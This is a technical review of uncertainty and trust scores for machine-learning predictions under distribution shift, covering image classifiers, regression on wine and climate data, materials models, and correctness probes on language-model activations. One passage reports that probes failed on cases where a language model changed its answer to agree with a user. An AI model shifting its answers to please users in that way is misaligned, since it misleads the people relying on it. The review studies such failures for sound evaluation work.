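On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a more accurate classifier and a better AUROC than another, but a worse area under the risk-coverage curve. The first method did worse on that measure because of a handful of its 446 errors, including four among its most confident 27% of predictions. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a method can score worse because of mistakes in the dataset.

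Their alternative depends only on AUROC and the classifier's accuracy a:

area = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

It equals half the probability that, of two randomly chosen predictions, either both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. With the accuracy of 0.8 in the day and night example, Score A gets 0.075 and Score B gets 0.044.

Some papers still use the original measure. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers the alternative but keeps a version of the original because it focuses on errors among the most confident predictions. The two measures ranked methods similarly there, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both measures. Reporting both seems best, since they can be computed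 from the same scores and labels.

Areas from different papers may not be comparable even when the measure has the same name. Jaeger and colleagues found that one earlier program ordered tied predictions arbitrarily, and another set the risk to zero at the lowest coverage, which favored some methods. Albzour and Lam warn that pooling predictions from several cross-validation rounds can produce a noticeably different area than averaging across rounds, because each round has its own temperature.

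### Newer scores

Softmax confidence is still the usual baseline in 2026. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that careful evaluations rarely find that more elaborate scores detect errors better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was best throughout.

*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) proposes a confidence score that takes more computation per image and is different from the Trust Score. The method makes small changes to an image until the network is almost certain of its original prediction. The score is the cosine similarity between the network's internal features for the original and altered images. A typical image needs little change, so its score is close to 1.

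On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, the TRUST score had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.011, compared with 0.024 for dropout. Combined with a training method called LogitNorm, it reached 0.006, compared with 0.009 for LogitNorm's own confidence. But the table omits a standard network's softmax confidence. In the 2022 study, a convolutional network of almost the same accuracy (94.35%, compared with 94.36%) had an area of 0.0056 with softmax confidence alone. This makes the missing comparison important, though it doesn't show that the TRUST score adds nothing, because the networks and code differ.

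Some of the other baseline results also look wrong. A score that ranks at random has an area equal to the error rate, which was 0.079 for the standard network. Five of the rival scores had areas between 0.076 and 0.083. Four of these add information to softmax confidence or a closely related score, so they should do much better than chance. Harikumar and Rana may have run them incorrectly.

Their tests under shift are more encouraging. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 photos or changed the brightness, accuracy still rose as they removed the predictions with the lowest scores. The distribution of scores also moved further from that of the training data as accuracy fell. These are a ranking test and a form of level test, respectively, and few papers include both. On tissue images from a new hospital, the area was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for dropout. Scoring is slow and can take several seconds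 per image on a graphics processor.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, make the strongest claim against softmax confidence. They argue that it misses some changes in a network's internal features because it barely responds to changes in certain directions. Their score, CANARY, measures how typical an image's features are for its class in those directions. They report that, with every setting chosen on in-distribution data, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift across five networks.

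If other researchers can reproduce this result, it would overturn the main finding of the 2022 study. The count includes ties, though, so we can infer little from it about the size of the improvement. Shin and Kim found the largest gains on natural shifts and wherever softmax confidence was weakest. They say a developer can predict the gain from how well softmax confidence performs on clean validation data.

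Adding information about features doesn't always improve error detection. *ShiftGuard* measured each photo's distance from the average features of its predicted class. On clean CIFAR-10 photos, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance and 0.881 for a combination of confidence, entropy and distance. The combination's weights were learned from 1,000 photos, only 76 of them misclassified, and were fitted to predict the probability of error rather than to rank the photos. The test used one network, trained once, and a deliberately simple distance that ignores correlations between features.

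## Regression scores that measure distance in other ways

The RETRO-score measures how unfamiliar an input is by its Euclidean distance from the nearest training cases. When all features have the same scale, each one influences this distance equally, even if it barely affects the predictions. Suppose a model uses alcohol but not pH to predict wine quality. A wine that differs from its nearest neighbor only in pH, by three standard deviations, is at a distance of 3. One that differs only in alcohol, by two standard deviations, is at a distance of 2. The first wine is rated as more unfamiliar, although the model's prediction for it is the same as for its neighbor.

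Researchers have tried deriving the distance from the model itself, weighting features by their importance, and replacing distance with an estimate of how densely the training data cover a region. Most of these measures are high when a prediction is doubtful, so negating them gives a trust score.

### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Schulam and Saria start from the bootstrap, a standard way to measure uncertainty. One draws n cases at random from the n training cases, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. One then refits the model, repeats this many times, and measures how much the predictions for a given input vary. For a neural network, this means training it again for every draw. Resampling uncertainty estimation instead approximates each refit from a single trained model:

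θ* = θ̂ − H⁻¹ L (w − 1)

Here θ̂ is the list of fitted parameters, θ* is the estimate of what they would have been with a new sample, and w counts how often each training case appears in that sample. Each column of L is the gradient of the loss for one training case, which measures how that loss changes as the parameters change. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves around the fitted parameters. The score is the standard deviation of the prediction across the samples.

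The simplest model predicts the same number for every case. With training outcomes of 4, 6 and 8 and a loss of half the squared error, the fitted number is 6, the gradients are 2, 0 and −2, and H is 3. If a new sample has the 4 twice, the 6 once and no 8, the formula gives 6 − 4/3 = 4.67. Refitting the model gives the same answer, since 4, 4 and 6 average 4.67. For most models, the formula is only approximate.

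Schulam and Saria argue that the score reflects two older criteria for a reliable prediction. The density criterion requires training cases similar to the new input. The local fit criterion requires the model to have small errors on those cases. For squared error and a large training set, both appear in one formula:

score² ≈ sum over training cases of rᵢ² · [g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xᵢ)]²

Here rᵢ is the model's error on training case i, and g(x) describes how the prediction at x changes with the parameters. The term in brackets measures similarity, so large errors on similar cases raise the score. H captures the density criterion. Where many training cases constrain the parameters, the loss curves sharply, so H⁻¹ and the score are small.

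Every sample in this procedure comes from the original training set, which limits what the score can detect under shift. In the invented sulfur dioxide example, a line fitted to white wines overestimates every red by 0.46 of a grade. Suppose the training set has 4,898 whites, whose sulfur dioxide has a standard deviation of 40 mg, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The score is then 0.010 for an average white and 0.025 for a red with 46 mg, but the error from the shift is 18 times larger than the red's score. The samples contain only whites, so every refitted line overestimates reds by nearly the same amount. With 100 times as many whites, the score would be ten times smaller and the error would still be 0.46.

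The score also misses changes in a feature that was always zero in training. The gradient for that feature's coefficient is zero for every training case, so resampling never changes the coefficient, and the score stays the same however large the feature becomes.

Schulam and Saria mention shift as a reason to audit models, but their experiments used only random splits. They trained a small neural network on each of eight regression datasets, with 20 splits per dataset. The eight included data on red wine but not white wine. They called a prediction wrong if its error exceeded a tolerance, computed the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions, and repeated this for many tolerances.

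Resampling uncertainty did better than three alternatives for most datasets and most tolerances. One alternative was a density estimate based on Euclidean distance. Another, the Laplace approximation, uses the Hessian but not the training errors, so it reflects density but not local fit. On power plant data, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, hardly better than chance.

They also turned the scores into probability forecasts and measured the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density a forecast assigns to the true outcome. Lower is better, and a forecast does badly if it is far off or its stated spread is too narrow or too wide. On red wine, resampling uncertainty scored 1.01, compared with 1.47 for the Laplace approximation and 0.93 for an ensemble of networks. On a small yacht dataset, the ensemble's lead was much larger, at 1.18 compared with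 3.02.

Calculating the score exactly takes a lot of computation for large models. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations but leave testing them to future work.

Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, applied the method to a classifier that recognizes phases of a simulated quantum system. The score was highest near the boundary between two phases, where the classifier made its mistakes. They also shuffled the components of some test inputs to make them out-of-distribution, but scored these with a different method, Local Ensembles. This method measures how much the loss at an input would change if the parameters moved in ways that hardly affect the training loss. Changing the coefficient of a feature that was always zero in training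 is one such move, so Local Ensembles can detect the change that resampling misses.

All the shuffled inputs had higher Local Ensembles scores than the ordinary inputs near them. The classifier's own confidence did not distinguish some of them from ordinary inputs, and for one it was higher than for the neighboring inputs. However, the network had only 720 parameters, and shuffled inputs are far stranger than most real data.

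### Density-Regression on red and white wine

*Density-Regression* builds the measure of unfamiliarity into the forecast. The network predicts both an average and a variance for each input. If z is the list of values in the network's last internal layer and p(z) is their estimated density in the training data, the variance is

variance = 1 / (2 · p(z) · e^s(z))

where s(z) is a term that the network learns. If s(z) stays the same, an input in a region with a hundredth of the density gets a standard deviation ten times as large. The density cancels out of the formula for the average, so it changes only the stated uncertainty.

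The developer first trains the network without the density, then freezes its internal layers and fits the density model to their values, and finally retrains the last layer with the density included. Distance therefore depends on features the network has learned to use. The paper proves that the variance grows without limit as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. This result gives little information about the variance at moderate distances, such as those between red and white wines.

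The paper tests this with a network trained on red wines. The table compares it with an ensemble of networks and with a single network that predicts a variance without using density:

| Measure | Density-Regression, reds | Density-Regression, whites | Ensemble, reds | Ensemble, whites | Single network, reds | Single network, whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
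| Negative log-likelihood | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Calibration error | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Stated spread | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.04 |

Density-Regression matches the ensemble almost exactly, and it runs about five times faster because it uses only one network. But the single network without the density term is nearly as good, so the wine results give little evidence that the term helps.

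The squared error rises from 0.36 on reds to 0.66 on whites. This is close to the rise from 0.42 to 0.73 estimated earlier from other papers, and it confirms that red to white is a usable direction for a level test. Density-Regression fails that test because its stated spread is 8% lower on whites, even though its root-mean-square error is 35% higher.

The paper doesn't state the units of the spread. If the spread is relative to how much the grades vary in each test set, it is about 0.94 grade points for both colors, so it still didn't widen. This may be because the whites look ordinary in the network's internal layers, or because the learned term s(z) offset the lower density. Reporting the average density for each color would distinguish these explanations.

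The calibration error falls from 0.68 to 0.43, which seems to show the opposite, but it falls because the predictions got worse. For regression, calibration error compares each stated percentile of the forecasts with the share of outcomes that fall below it. If 3% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, the gap is 0.07, and the calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps. On reds, the stated spread was much wider than the actual errors. On whites, the errors grew and so came closer to the spread. The same thing happened with the ensemble and the single network.

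Four of the nine methods in the paper widened their spread on whites. Three of those four were worse calibrated on whites than on reds, in part because their spread was already too wide. A score can pass a level test while its calibration gets worse, or fail the test while its calibration improves.

A weather experiment gave a similar result. The networks learned to predict temperature from measurements at one German weather station between 2009 and 2016, and the test data came from another station in 2022. Density-Regression's error rose from 0.08 to 0.14 in normalized units, but its spread stayed at 0.09. At the new station, Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble had a better log-likelihood (−2.44 compared with −2.16).

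### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often measure something at a few hundred sites and use a model to map it across a continent. Some places on the map have climates or soils unlike any of the sampled sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the places where its cross-validation error applies on average. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The method has six steps:

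1. Scale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance, which is how much the model's squared error rises if one shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
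5. Compute the same index for every training point, using only neighbors from other folds.
6. Take the 95th percentile of the training values as the cut-off. Places with a higher index are outside the area.

Suppose temperature has an importance of 3 and rainfall has an importance of 1. A place that differs from the nearest site by one standard deviation in temperature and two in rainfall is at a distance of 3.6. If the two differences were swapped, the distance would be 6.1. Without the importance weights, it would be 2.2 in both cases.

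The fifth step ties the cut-off to the error estimate. If the cross-validation folds were random, each held-out point probably had close neighbors in the training folds. The measured error then applies only to new places with similarly close neighbors.

Testing this requires knowing the true outcome everywhere on the map, so Meyer and Pebesma used simulated data. They created 81 artificial outcomes across Europe from real climate data and, for each one, drew three random samples at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 sites), which gave 972 cases. In each case, they trained a random forest and compared its cross-validation error with its true error inside and outside the area. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, the cross-validation error and the error inside the area differed by only 0.002 on average, while the error outside was much larger.

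They describe one case in detail, with 50 sites and an outcome between 0 and 1. The cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it, and 0.10 for the whole map. These figures imply that only about 4% of the map was outside the area, but that this part produced about half of the total squared error. The dissimilarity index correlated with the absolute error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

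In another version, they sampled ten points around each of the 50 sites. They estimated the error first with random folds and then by holding out whole clusters:

| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | Size of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 | smaller |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 | larger |

Both error estimates are accurate, but for different parts of the map. Random folds measure how well the model predicts points next to its training data, so their estimate applies to only a small area. Holding out clusters measures how well the model predicts new places, which gives a larger error that applies to a wider area.

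Results in practice will probably be worse than these, because the artificial outcome was an exact function of the climate data, with no noise or concept shift. Meyer and Pebesma say that the index will be less closely related to the error when the features predict the outcome poorly, as they do for wine. They also chose the cut-off using the same 972 simulations that show it works, and they warn that these all share a similar design. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, the version published in 2021 instead sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

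The importance weights can also hide a shift. Suppose all the training sites are in lowlands where altitude varies too little to affect the predictions much. Altitude then gets a weight close to zero, even if it matters a lot in the mountains. Scaling enlarges small differences in altitude, but not enough to make up for this. In a linear model with independent features, the weight is proportional to a feature's variance and scaling divides by its standard deviation, so a given change in a feature adds less to the distance if the feature varied less in training. Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights instead, which would avoid the problem if they knew that altitude matters.

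### Density estimates for materials

Chemists and materials scientists face a similar problem when they use a model trained on some kinds of material to screen others. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel density estimation for this. The method places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where training points are dense and low where they are sparse. It scales the features first because each bump has the same width in every direction.

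Density has some advantages over distance to the nearest point. If one new material is near a single isolated training point and another is equally far from each of 50 training points, their nearest distances are the same, but the density is 50 times higher at the second. Density also detects gaps. If the training data form a ring, the density is low in the empty middle, even though the middle is inside the data's outer boundary. Resampling uncertainty can miss such gaps. For a straight line fitted to equal clusters at 0 and 10, with the same noise in both, the uncertainty is lowest at 5, where there are no data.

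The bumps in this method have finite width, so the density is exactly zero beyond their edges. Remote materials therefore all get the same lowest score, as remote inputs do with ALICE.

The density depends only on the training inputs, so a linear model and a neural network trained on the same materials get the same values. It also gives every feature equal weight, the weakness that Meyer and Pebesma tried to fix. The researcher uses the model only to choose a cut-off, by checking how its errors change as density falls.

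Schultz and colleagues note that there is no single correct definition of a model's domain, so they test density against four:

- The material is chemically similar to the training data.
- The error on that material is below a threshold.
- The average error on a group of materials is below a threshold.
- The stated uncertainty for a group of materials is accurate enough.

They use groups because a model can predict a very unfamiliar material well by luck. They divide a group's root mean squared error by the standard deviation of its outcomes, so a model that always predicts the group's average outcome scores 1.

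To check the stated uncertainties, they divide each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the uncertainties are right, these ratios should follow a standard normal distribution. The miscalibration area is the area between the cumulative distribution of the ratios and that of the standard normal. For normally distributed errors centered on zero, the area is 0.80 if the errors are typically twice as large as stated and 0.40 if they are half as large. If the spread is right but every prediction is shifted up by one stated standard deviation, the area is 1.

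The tests covered four datasets of material properties and one synthetic dataset, with random forests and ensembles of three other types of model. The test sets differed increasingly from the training data. Materials in low-density regions were generally chemically unlike the training data, and predictions for them had larger errors and less accurate uncertainties. The method could separate reliable from unreliable predictions for most datasets and models. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the same approach to many more properties and reports informative results for almost all of them.

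Schultz and colleagues calibrated each ensemble's uncertainty on errors from five-fold cross-validation. Their most useful finding may be that this uncertainty became unreliable in unfamiliar regions, where a user needs it most. Density-Regression's spread had the same problem when it failed to widen on white wines. A density estimate can therefore show where another score's calibration probably no longer holds.

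### Held-out groups and added noise

With a random split, almost every test case has similar cases in the training set, so the test can't show how errors grow with distance. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the area of applicability, presents an alternative. The user groups training cases with similar features into clusters, holds out each cluster in turn, and records the error and dissimilarity index of the held-out cases. The user repeats this with different numbers of clusters, from three up to one per case, to cover a wide range of dissimilarity. The user can then fit a curve that predicts error from the index and draw a map of expected error. The user also has to recalculate the cut-off for the area of applicability, which will probably rise because the model has now been tested on less familiar cases.

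Holding out a group keeps each outcome paired with its own input, and the features still vary together as they do in reality. Adding noise breaks both links, as in de Bie and colleagues' tests, where error and distance rose together almost automatically.

One of the experiments in *Density-Regression* includes both kinds of shift. The networks learned to estimate the distance to each point in photographs of indoor scenes. The first shifted test set had the same kind of scenes with noise designed to increase the model's error, and the second had outdoor driving scenes. These are the results for Density-Regression:

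| Measure | Indoor | Indoor with noise | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.360 |
| Stated spread | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| Calibration error | 0.08 | 0.54 | 20.7 |

The spread widened under both shifts, unlike on wine, but not by enough. Outdoors, the error was ten times larger than indoors, while the spread was less than four times larger. The test with noise did not show how badly calibration would fail outdoors, where the calibration error was 38 times higher. It was more useful for choosing between methods, because the six methods ranked in the same order of calibration error in both tests, except for two neighbors that swapped places.

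Holding out clusters based on the features favors scores that measure distance, because these clusters are far from the rest of the data by construction. Groups based on something else, such as wine color, weather station or hospital, may have features similar to the rest of the data but a different relation between features and outcome. A distance score could do well on held-out clusters and still miss errors caused by this difference, so a convincing test needs both kinds of group.

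None of these papers compares all four methods on the same shifted data. The closest comparison is Schulam and Saria's experiment, in which resampling uncertainty usually beat a density estimate on random splits. The density estimate could do better on held-out groups. In a random split, most test cases resemble many training cases, and the model's errors on those provide information that density leaves out. In a held-out group, every resampled model may make the same mistake, as with the red wines, while the density of the training data still falls.

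## Scores for language model answers on unfamiliar tasks

Distance scores need training data to measure from, which is a problem for large language models because their training sets run to trillions of words and most developers don't publish them. Even with the data, these scores might not help much. "What is 4,817 × 396?" closely resembles thousands of multiplication problems online, but the model could still get it wrong. Most scores for language models therefore use the model's answers or its activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute.

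### Shift for the model and shift for the score

Developers fit some of these scores to separate data, so two kinds of shift can occur. A task may be unlike anything in the model's training data, or unlike the task the developer used to fit the score.

Suppose a developer fits a score on trivia questions and then uses it on algebra. The model may have trained on millions of algebra problems, in which case the shift affects only the score. If the model instead has to write code in a programming language released after its training, and the developer fitted the score on graded attempts at that same task, the shift affects only the model. The score may then be accurate even if most of the code is wrong.

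Outside researchers can usually be sure only about the second kind of shift, because they know what data they fitted the score on. Low accuracy may mean a task is unfamiliar to the model, but familiar tasks can also be hard.

### Stated confidence and answer agreement

The simplest score is the model's stated confidence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show the model a question and ten ranges of probability, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They prompt it to reason about its uncertainty and then give a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to answer correctly.

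Developers can use this score without fitting it to graded questions, but they can also use graded questions to correct it. Isotonic regression, for example, maps each stated value to roughly the accuracy observed at that value, without reversing the order of any two values. The corrected score depends on the questions used for the correction and may be wrong on other tasks. Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning and reports better calibration even on tasks outside the training set, although the calibration error there was often still high.

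Answer agreement takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates each answer.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Use the share of answers in the largest group as the score.

This score is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree, so if seven of ten agree, the score is 0.7. The main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times out of ten, the score is 0.9. Sampling more answers doesn't fix this. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Yang and colleagues found that going from 5 answers to 20 raised the score's squared error on trivia from 0.127 to 0.141. Twenty answers also take about twenty times as much compute as one.

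### Correctness probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. A simple version works like this:

1. Give the model many questions with known answers, and record its activations at the end of each question.
2. Let it answer, and grade the answers.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The direction from the second average to the first is the probe.
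4. For a new question, measure how far its activations lie along this direction from the midpoint of the two averages.

Other probes use logistic regression to find the direction, which also turns the score into a probability. Some use the activations after the answer instead, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question can get different scores. Running a probe on the question alone takes less compute than generating a single word.

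In an invented example with two activations, the averages on trivia are (3, 1) for questions the model gets right and (1, 1) for those it gets wrong. The probe therefore uses only the first activation, and its score is that activation minus 2. On algebra, the averages are (5, 3) for right answers and (5, 1) for wrong ones. The probe gives both an average score of 3, compared with 1 for correct trivia answers. Its algebra scores are overconfident and don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the second activation separates them well.

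### Probes fitted on one dataset and tested on seven

Yang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked each question 100 times and used the share of correct answers as the target, so each score applies to a question rather than to one answer. They measured error with the Brier score, which here is the mean squared difference between each question's score and its share of correct answers. Giving every question a score of 0.5 produces an error of at most 0.25.

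They fitted probes on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. These are some of the results for gpt-oss-20b:

| Test dataset | Model's accuracy | Probe fitted on same dataset | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on GSM8K | Fitted on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 65% | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.569 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 4% | 0.026 | 0.089 | 0.863 | 0.026 |
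| GSM8K (math word problems) | 96% | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.853 |
| MATH (harder math) | 96% | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.783 |
| AIME (competition math) | 69% | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.125 | 0.385 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 84% | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.728 |
| GPQA (harder exam questions) | 67% | 0.146 | 0.151 | 0.227 | 0.570 |

This table shows that one kind of shift can occur without the other. The model almost always fails on SimpleQA, and the probe fitted on SimpleQA predicts these failures well. The same probe has an error of 0.853 on GSM8K, where the model is almost always right.

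The largest errors probably come from probes that learned little more than how often the model is right on their own dataset. A probe has little else to learn when nearly all the examples have the same outcome. Giving every SimpleQA question a score of 0.96, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, would produce an error between 0.84 and 0.88, and the GSM8K probe's error of 0.863 is in this range. A constant score of 0.04 on GSM8K would give the same range, which also includes the SimpleQA probe's error on GSM8K.

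This also weakens the evidence for transfer within a subject. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well to other datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics. But gpt-oss-20b is right about 96% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH, so a constant score would transfer between them too. The probe fitted on SimpleQA did very badly on TriviaQA, even though both datasets test factual knowledge.

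The TriviaQA probe had plenty of right and wrong answers to learn from, and its scores were still informative on other tasks. Its error was 0.089 on SimpleQA and 0.027 on GSM8K, while a constant score of 0.65 would have errors of at least 0.37 and 0.09. But this depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's error on GSM8K was 0.241, higher than the error of a constant score equal to that model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

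The next table shows each score's largest error across the seven datasets. The last row is for a probe fitted on TriviaQA and GSM8K together.

| Score | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.274 | 0.467 | 0.189 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.208 | 0.152 | 0.141 |
| Probe fitted on GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
| Probe fitted on TriviaQA | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.151 |
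| Probe fitted on both | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.126 |

Agreement needs no graded questions and never did terribly, so it is a reasonable choice for an unknown task if the computation it requires is acceptable. Stated confidence worked well for gpt-oss-20b, where it beat the probe fitted on the same dataset in five of seven cases, but for Qwen3-8B it was worse than a constant 0.5 on four datasets. Fitting a probe on two very different datasets prevented the worst failures, but for gpt-oss-20b on MATH, the combined probe had an error of 0.055, higher than either single-dataset probe.

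### Ranking answers on other tasks

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used AUROC to measure how well probes rank questions. They used the difference between averages described above to fit probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They compared the probes with stated confidence and with a classifier that sees only the text of the question. That classifier shows how much one can predict from topic and wording, without the model's activations. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

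| Test dataset | Probe | Stated confidence | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

The probe ranked answers well on every dataset except GSM8K, where it was no better than chance. The text-only classifier did much worse outside TriviaQA, so the probe must have picked up more than topic and wording. Stated confidence did better than the probe on arithmetic for this model, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues aren't quite right when they write that their probe generalizes better than both alternatives on everything but GSM8K.

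For all six models, the AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.50 and 0.60. About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a fairly good probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000, but results on GSM8K stayed near chance regardless of the number of training questions.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the model may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the probes reached 0.78 to 0.86 on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the outcome may depend on mistakes along the way. All three models in Yang and colleagues' study solved at least 93% of these problems, but the models here solved only 11 to 44%, possibly because the prompts led them to answer without writing out their working. Repeating the test with full solutions would show whether the failure depends on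 this.

### The case against a general signal of correctness

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. When the training questions came only from TriviaQA, the predictions were often badly calibrated on other datasets, and mostly too low. More varied training data improved calibration but made the predictions too high.

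Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes across ten datasets. Most transferred better than chance, but they usually kept little or no advantage over a score based on the model's output probabilities. They concluded that models have "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness rather than a universal one.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that adding more training tasks won't solve the problem of poor transfer to unfamiliar tasks. They fitted probes on seven datasets of factual, biology and math questions, using three models. The probes transferred among the general factual datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. When they trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially.

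They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). They then searched for the combination of six tasks' probes that worked best on the seventh task, and it did worse than a probe trained on that task. If the tasks shared a signal, one would expect some combination to recover it.

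### The case that training was too narrow

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that training probes on more varied data made a large difference. They first fitted probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On three other datasets, covering science questions, common sense and factual claims, the average AUROC was 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five models trained to follow instructions, but older GPT-2 models gained almost nothing.

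Cho and colleagues ran different tests from Azizian and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Cho and colleagues averaged over three datasets that all test factual or everyday knowledge, and Azizian and colleagues also found transfer between factual datasets. Cho and colleagues left a fourth dataset out of the average because its format was very different, and the TruthfulQA probe scored below chance on it. They also gave the models right and wrong answers to read, while Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers. A model's own wrong answers are ones it assigned enough probability to generate. These are probably harder to detect, and they are the errors a trust score has to detect in practice.

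*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and task-specific directions exist side by side, so a failed transfer may only mean that the probe found a specific one. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and true or false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on one of these types worked on the others but failed on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the types of data did well on every type.

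That last result is weaker evidence for a general signal than it seems, because the probe was tested on the same types of data it was trained on. Suppose correctness changes only the first activation on trivia and only the second on algebra. A probe that adds the two activations can rank answers on both tasks, even though the tasks share no signal. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. A test for a general signal therefore needs a task that was left out of training.

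Work by Ying and colleagues weakens the argument from perpendicular directions, because two probes with a low cosine similarity can still use the same signal. Activations vary a lot in some directions and barely in others, but ordinary cosine similarity counts every direction equally. Suppose the first activation has a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1. Probes with weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their scores are almost identical because the second activation hardly matters. Ying and colleagues weighted the similarity by how much the activations vary and vary together. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured directly still needs explaining.

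### Results since then

More recent experiments mostly find that scores transfer between similar tasks but not between very different ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on either GSM8K or OlympiadBench, a set of harder math problems, and tested it on the other. In both directions, the probe was better than every baseline at choosing which problems the model should abandon. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer between datasets that need similar reasoning, but no consistent benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics.

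The direction of transfer can matter too. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested probes on TriviaQA and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The probes transferred much better from MNLI to TriviaQA than in the other direction.

Some failures come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers learned to separate simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes on middle layers didn't have this problem. A researcher who tested only an early layer could have wrongly concluded that the model has no signal that separates true from false for both simple and negated statements.

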